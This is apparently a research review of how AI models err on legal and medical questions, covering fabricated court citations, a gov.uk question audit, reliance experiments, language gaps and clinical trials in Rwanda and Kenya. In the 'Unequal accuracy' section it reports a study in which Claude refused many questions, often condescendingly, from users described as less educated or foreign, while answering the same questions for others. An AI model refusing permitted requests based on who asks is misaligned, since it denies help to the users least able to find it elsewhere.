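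People who represent themselves often use AI because they can't get a lawyer, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The lawyers in the database mostly work in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that half of the firms were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. She did not compare these figures with such firms' share of all court filings, so they don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Some may have worse access to legal databases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions.

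The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. However, the total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 cases from the fourth quarter. Some of the additions were therefore probably older decisions, and the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

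Other counts differ because they use different rules. Lee (2026), a barrister, lists 100 British entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people or companies without a lawyer. He includes suspected and disputed cases from all years, and some of the false citations may not involve AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched only published 2026 judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 decisions that flagged fictitious citations.

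### Invented law in smaller jurisdictions

Few of the recorded cases come from very small or poorly funded legal systems, although Stephens mentions Papua New Guinea. The closest examples with published details come from an Australian state and a Canadian province, which have their own laws but belong to large, well-documented legal systems.

In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), a man without a lawyer asked Western Australia's Court of Appeal to transfer criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The judgment, which Charlotin quotes, found no legal basis for the transfer and called the authorities he cited "fictitious". The court thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT but didn't establish this. If he used one, it supplied authorities where none existed, as models did in Alrajeh's test on Saudi law. The court also found no merit in the rest of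 his appeal, so the invented cases probably didn't change the result.

In *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner* (2025), a party cited the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" before the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to Charlotin, the tribunal found that no such act exists and declined to consider it. British Columbia does have a Fraudulent Conveyance Act, so the invented title would look plausible to anyone who half remembered the real one. Charlotin attributes the citation to a lawyer and lists the use of AI as implied.

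Checking whether a Canadian province has a particular statute is fairly easy because the full list is online. But a judge in a country with incomplete law reports may be unable to tell an invented ruling from a real, unpublished one.

### Why the counts are not error rates

A fabricated citation enters a database only after a series of steps:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with invented material × share the court notices × share of those decisions that researchers find

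All of these factors can differ between countries. In the following invented example, filings written with AI are five times as likely to contain fabrications in the small country as in the large one.

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Written with AI | 20% | 20% |
| Of those, with invented material | 1% | 5% |
| Fabrications the court notices | 50% | 20% |
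| Decisions that researchers find | 60% | 25% |
| Recorded cases | 600 | 1 |
| Recorded cases per 1,000 filings | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The small country looks slightly safer even after adjusting for the number of filings. Nobody knows the real values of most of these factors, but they clearly vary. Charlotin told Robert that he finds American cases more easily than others, since court records are easier to obtain in the United States. But the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out in 2025 that many decisions by American state trial courts never reach a searchable database.

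The database also can't show whether thin documentation causes the errors. Vaquill found that the most common subjects in the 587 American cases involving lawyers were contract, tort (claims for injury or damage), civil rights and employment. These subjects are hardly obscure, but they are also very common kinds of lawsuit, and a contract case can depend on an obscure point. The database doesn't identify the AI tool in 466 of the 587 cases, so it is also of little use for comparing models.

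The database's main limitation is that it covers only errors that someone put before a court. A tenant in Jersey who believed the English rule applied and never made a claim would not appear in it. Charlotin does record some real cases cited for the wrong point, which was the more common fault in the test by Manrique and colleagues, but only if a court noticed the error. He considers the total number of cases fairly small. That may be true of fabrications detected in court, but it is weak evidence about wrong answers in general.

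### An audit of questions about public services

An audit avoids the problem of undetected errors because the researchers mark every answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a large audit that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, carried out with NASA and several universities.

The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers based on them. The questions imitated the style of those on public forums such as Reddit, and each imaginary user had an age, income, level of education and UK home nation. The audit tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500, all without search.

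A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score was a version of F1, the measure of matching claims used in the test of Colombian law, with coverage calculated as the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1. The table shows four of the eleven models, which newer versions have since replaced.

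| Model | Average score | Median score | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% |

GPT-5.2's typical answer was nearly perfect, but its average was lower than Claude's because more of its answers were very bad. The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detected when they declined wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's rate of declining was clearly above zero.

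The scores are probably too generous. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, yet its score implies that the marking model accepted at least 77% of its claims. Either Claude repeated itself a lot or the marking model accepted claims that weren't in the reference. The coverage figure also counts supported claims rather than the distinct facts they cover, so a long answer can get full marks for coverage and still omit a deadline the user needed. However, Majithia and colleagues found that people's judgments of a sample of answers largely agreed with the marking model's.

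The Open Data Institute published several examples of model errors, one of which closely resembles the Jersey problem. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, which has its own payment. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when.

We can't tell from these examples how often models apply one nation's rules in another, because the main results are broken down by model rather than by the user's home nation. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied particularly on specialised or less common questions, but gives no figures. Gov.uk is a limited source for testing local rules, since Scotland and Northern Ireland publish much of their guidance on their own websites.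 Gov.uk is also unusually clear and well organised, so models may do worse on the rules of governments with poorer websites.

When the researchers gave the models example answers to imitate, the average score fell for six models and rose for the other five. These results do not support the institute's announcement, which also warns that models became less accurate with the examples, and they make no clear case against asking for shorter answers.

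In May 2026 the British government launched its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service (2026) says the chatbot links to official guidance, tells users when to check it and is monitored for accuracy. If the chatbot's error rates were published for each nation, this evidence from real questions would fill the main gap in the audit.

### Surveys of courts

Unlike court cases and audits, surveys can show who uses AI. The most widely quoted figures on courts come from a survey that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, ran in late 2023. In it, 44% of respondents had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training (UNESCO, 2024).

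*Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) explains that the survey had 563 respondents from 96 countries, or about six per country. That is too few to show much about the courts of any one country. The respondents came from UNESCO's own network and included lawyers and researchers as well as judges. Half of those who had used AI for work did so only monthly or had tried it once. Yet DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) cites the survey as showing that 44% of judicial professionals in 96 countries reported "actively using ChatGPT".

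Colombia has much better figures. In July 2024 the council that runs its judiciary invited all court employees to complete a survey, and more than 8% of them did (3,152 people). Among those who responded, 920 (29%) had used an AI tool to make their work easier or faster. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, in which case the true share was lower. Nobody responded from Guainía, Vaupés or Vichada, three remote and thinly populated departments, so the survey can't show whether court staff there use AI more or less than those in Bogotá.

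Gutiérrez and Peralta also surveyed court employees who took a 50-hour course on AI. Of the 1,391 who answered at the start, 34% had used AI at work, compared with 56% of the 824 who answered at the end. Part of this rise may be due to differences in who completed the second survey. The most common use of chatbots was searching for case law (59%), and about half of respondents used them to look up legislation. Both uses are risky with a model that lacks search, since only about half of the citations in the test of Colombian law were correct. In Brazil's national survey, only 15% of judges and 11% of other staff reported searching for case law this way, although the questionnaires differed.

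Most of the Colombian respondents said they checked or corrected a chatbot's answers, or used them only to understand an issue before writing their own text. At the start of the course, 4% admitted to using answers without checking them, and 1% did at the end. People may not like to admit this, and the survey didn't test whether their checks would catch a real ruling cited for the wrong point. More than 80% used free versions of AI tools. In December 2024 the council told staff not to use free versions of general-purpose chatbots.

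All these surveys are more than two years old, and use has probably grown a lot since. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law students working at firms used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. But such figures mostly describe people who already work in law.

### What providers could publish

Much less is known about members of the public with legal or medical problems. Medicine appears to have no record comparable to Charlotin's, because consultations are private and a doctor has no duty to publish a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. Someone with a rare disease who accepts a wrong suggestion may not learn of the error for years.

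The companies that run chatbots hold the best evidence. They could estimate how many people ask about the law of small countries, which languages those people use and perhaps whether they mention having a lawyer or doctor. The companies could also pay local experts to mark a random sample of the answers, with users' personal details removed. Few companies publish error rates by jurisdiction, disease or language, so outsiders have to rely on their own test questions.

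Even complete records from chatbot providers would leave out people who can't use these services. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, estimates that 150 million adults in Southeast Asia, a third of the region's adults, remain digitally excluded. Many of them probably also live where lawyers and specialist doctors are scarce.

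## Studies of users' reliance and of unequal outcomes

Experiments can measure how often people reject wrong answers from AI models, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can watch what participants do with them. A court record shows that somebody relied on an invented case, but not how many other people got a similar answer and rejected it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

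Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75–0.78, so it contained information about errors that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

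In the multiple-choice tests, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. The model was wrong about half the time, but participants agreed with it 82% of the time. Overruling it did not improve their accuracy, since they were right on 33% of the questions where they disagreed and the model was right on 39%.

The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are long out of date, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence. But someone who asks about a thinly documented subject is often in a similar position, with a doubtful answer and no knowledge to check it against.

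*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which models to trust. Participants discussed five questions, mostly on science, probability and logic, with a model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right then persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong did so 21% of the time. When participants did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they did not learn to distrust the model that had always been wrong.

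This kind of feedback is scarce on many thinly documented subjects. For example, a tenant who drops a valid claim because of a wrong answer may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Wrong advice on obscure details

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came closer to studying thin documentation. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that hardly anyone has described online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

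The table shows one of these experiments. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| Model available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No model, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| Model available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

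Participants who could consult the model almost never admitted they didn't know, and they were far more confident but right less often. Having money at stake made them consult the model slightly less and improved their accuracy, but it hardly changed how often they declined to answer. In a later experiment, the model's advice appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice, compared with 35% without it.

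These experiments show how people respond when a model is wrong, but they don't measure how often models are wrong. GPT-5.5 and other stronger models could often answer all but the hardest question correctly. The ten cents at stake was also a small loss compared with losing a home. Still, the results are another reason for models to abstain on obscure subjects, since people who got no answer were much more willing to admit that they didn't know.

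### Members of the public with medical and legal problems

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, listed the conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

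The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but in only 66–73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, because they often failed to pick out the model's better suggestions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

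All three models are now outdated, and the participants were not ill. Missing details could be a bigger problem for someone with a rare disease, who may not know which odd symptom matters. A newer product has also done badly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, advised waiting 24–48 hours in more than half of the emergencies.

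*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared people's willingness to act on legal advice from GPT-4o and from British lawyers, covering traffic, planning and property law. People could tell the two apart but were still more willing to act on the model's advice. The experiment did not test whether the advice would have worked.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 American cases about unlicensed legal advice into conversations with 23 models. By the standards of those cases, 58.4% of the responses contained advice that only a lawyer may give, and newer models gave it more often. The models were also less likely to recommend a lawyer or legal aid organisation in their second response than in their first.

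Naming the user's state made 21 of the 23 models more likely to give legal advice, typically by about four percentage points. Users who name the place, as Wang and Suresh recommend, may therefore also get more definite advice about a law the model has little information about.

Four lawyers each reviewed ten of the conversations. They objected mainly that the models gave advice without getting essential facts. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, for example, several models suggested bankruptcy without checking whether the person could afford to keep the house. The review was small and did not compare the advice with having no help. Lawyers also have an interest in who may give legal advice, and Escher and colleagues note that lawyers start more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do.

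### Warnings, hedges and refusals

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". The researchers then analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants were better at judging whether these answers were correct, but their own answers to the questions were no better. A user who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one, but may ask someone else. Matching wording to confidence also helps only if that confidence is informative, which is least certain on rare subjects.

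Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the model more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

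Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that disclaimer with detailed cards about the risks of language models. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust in models for health information by nearly half a standard deviation, and cards about health risks lowered it most. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model.

Without the cards, people who knew less about language models trusted them more. The cards reduced this difference, but only people who understood the models better became more confident about when to use them. The researchers measured only attitudes, so we don't know whether anyone made better decisions.

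A model's refusals to answer may also help specialists more than other people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had seen a model abstain accepted 67.2% of its later advice, compared with 41.4% for experts who had always received an answer. The first group's final answers were also correct more often. Non-experts showed no sign of a similar benefit.

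The effect of a hedge also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. The model hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers tend to. But bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging. The study covered only five languages, all with plenty of text, and nobody seems to have tested how speakers of Amharic or Mizo interpret a model's hedges.

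### Unequal accuracy

Two people who ask the same question in the same language can get answers of different quality. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of an imaginary user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On science questions, the differences were smaller and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

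Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. It often refused condescendingly, even though it correctly answered some of the same questions for other users. Missing training text about the subject can't explain this, since the questions were identical. The results may exaggerate what happens in practice, because most of the descriptions were model-written caricatures. The models tested are also long outdated, and the experiment involved no real users.

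*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical examples in each of nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the tests with fixed answers, average accuracy was 2–4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

The models behind these averages differed widely. For the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, average accuracy was only 1.9–5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. The gap was 26.8 points for the open model Qwen2.5-72B and 13.6–20.8 points for three specialist medical models. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers, perhaps to protect patients' data, could serve Zulu speakers much worse than one that uses a leading commercial model.

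Translation quality also affected the results. After the experts revised the questions, scores in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points, some rising and others falling. A gap of a few points on a machine-translated test may therefore reflect the translation as much as the model. *HealMed* also translated its questions from English, so it measures whether models can use well-documented medicine in another language, not whether they know about local diseases or health services.

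*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which covers 20 languages, also reports marked disparities for those with little text. The script people write in may put them at a further disadvantage. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well models judged the urgency of real messages to an Indian maternal health charity, some in native scripts and some in Latin letters. It estimates that the gap in accuracy between scripts could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at that charity alone.

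That number is a projection of errors, not a count of women who received worse care. A nurse might correct some of the errors before anyone acted on them, and others would make no difference to treatment. The harm from an error depends on whether the user believes it, whether somebody catches it in time and how much the user has to lose. All of these could differ between rich and poor users, but researchers have seldom measured them. Unequal accuracy is therefore good reason to suspect unequal harm, but weak evidence of its size.

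### What imperfect advice is worth

Some people argue that errors fall on those least able to check them, and others that imperfect help is better than none. A simple calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose a user follows a model's advice, right advice is worth G, wrong advice costs L, and having no advice is worth 0. If the model is right with probability p, the average value of its advice is

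value = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

p = L / (G + L)

The table shows the results when right advice is worth 1.

| Cost of wrong advice | Value at 90% accuracy | Value at 60% accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |

A model that is right 60% of the time is worse than no help if an error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, but better than no help if the harm and good are equal. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed uses the same arithmetic, with the break-even accuracy as the confidence threshold.

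The same calculation shows that a model's advice can help a user who catches some of its errors and harm one who catches none. Suppose a lawyer spots and rejects half of a model's wrong answers, while a tenant spots none. If the model is right 60% of the time, and following a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, its advice is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 to the lawyer and 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 to the tenant.

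If the user's alternative to consulting a model is worth B rather than 0, the break-even accuracy becomes (B + L) / (G + L). With G at 1 and L at 2, a search engine worth 0.3 to the user raises the break-even accuracy from 67% to about 77%. The control group in the experiment by Bean and colleagues had alternatives of this kind and did better at naming conditions than people with a model. But if a tenant is about to miss a court deadline, or a patient has an infection that is getting worse, doing nothing might be worth −0.5, which would lower the break-even accuracy to 50%.

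Abstention can raise or lower the total value of a model's answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Suppose it could do so by discarding exactly half. Of 1,000 answers, it would keep 375 right ones and about 20 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −2, the total value rises from 250 to about 335. If a wrong answer is worth −1, the total falls from 500 to about 355. A developer who chooses one threshold for everybody is therefore likely to make the model abstain too often for some users and too rarely for others.

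The formula leaves out what people stop doing once they have advice. In a theoretical model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a decision-maker chooses a treatment without knowing which of three conditions a patient has. Without AI, a diagnostic test is worth paying for. With an AI system that perfectly identifies the severe condition, the test no longer seems worth its cost. The decision-maker skips it, and the value of the treatment decisions falls by about 17.6%. Saving the cost of the test more than makes up for this loss, but in another example the total value falls even after counting the savings. Accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off if it stops them from consulting a better source.

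### How everyone can gain while the gap widens

In an invented example, right advice gains a tenant 1 point and wrong advice loses them 1 point. A model is right 90% of the time for a tenant in London and 60% of the time for one in Jersey. If neither has any other help, the model's advice is worth an average of 0.8 points to the London tenant and 0.2 to the Jersey tenant. Both gain, but the London tenant gains 0.6 points more.

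If the London tenant already had an adviser whose help was worth 0.7, and the model raises this to 0.8 while the Jersey tenant still goes from 0 to 0.2, the gap narrows from 0.7 to 0.6. Testing a model's accuracy for each person therefore isn't enough to show whether it widens a gap, because that also depends on what help they had before.

Better models could widen or narrow the gap. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that progress on legal benchmarks mainly benefits lawyers, because the benchmarks assume clear, complete questions, which lawyers can write but people representing themselves often can't. But the strongest models in *HealMed* had the smallest gaps between languages. If people everywhere could use those models, the gap in accuracy might shrink even though users would still differ in skill.

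### Evidence on outcomes

The argument for using help from imperfect AI models is strongest where specialists are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Experts used 11 measures to rate a sample of answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses.

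The models outscored the clinicians on every measure. The best model, Gemini 2, beat local doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, the scores of the four models that gave usable answers fell by only 0.15 points. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, while a doctor's cost $5.43.

The clinicians wrote shorter answers and lost marks mostly for leaving things out, so part of the models' lead may reflect length. Nurses had also rejected questions that lacked important details, which removed the problem that Bean and colleagues found most damaging. The study is evidence that models can give useful advice in a thinly documented language, but it did not follow patients, so it does not show whether anyone's health improved.

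*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Kenya that followed patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years' training, to work with or without a language model. The model checked their notes during consultations and suggested changes, at a cost of about four cents per patient. Officers with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

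Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, 2.2% had a treatment failure within 14 days with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the model, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients and makes a large one unlikely.

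The officers may have missed some of the possible benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. The officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, so ignoring good advice can matter as much as trusting bad advice. The experts found 4% of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe, and the model caused no serious harm in the trial. But the trial had too few patients to detect rare harms, and most had common illnesses such as infections. In the RaDaR trial, doctors diagnosing rare diseases became more accurate with a model but also made more confident errors.

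Evidence on legal outcomes is thinner. According to Escher and colleagues, the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil courts has risen by more than 50% from earlier averages since ChatGPT appeared. They also cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. Part of the difference could come from bad drafting, or from weaker cases if AI has helped some people bring cases they would otherwise have abandoned. A comparison of outcomes alone can't separate these explanations, and it leaves out people who used a model to settle a dispute before it reached court.
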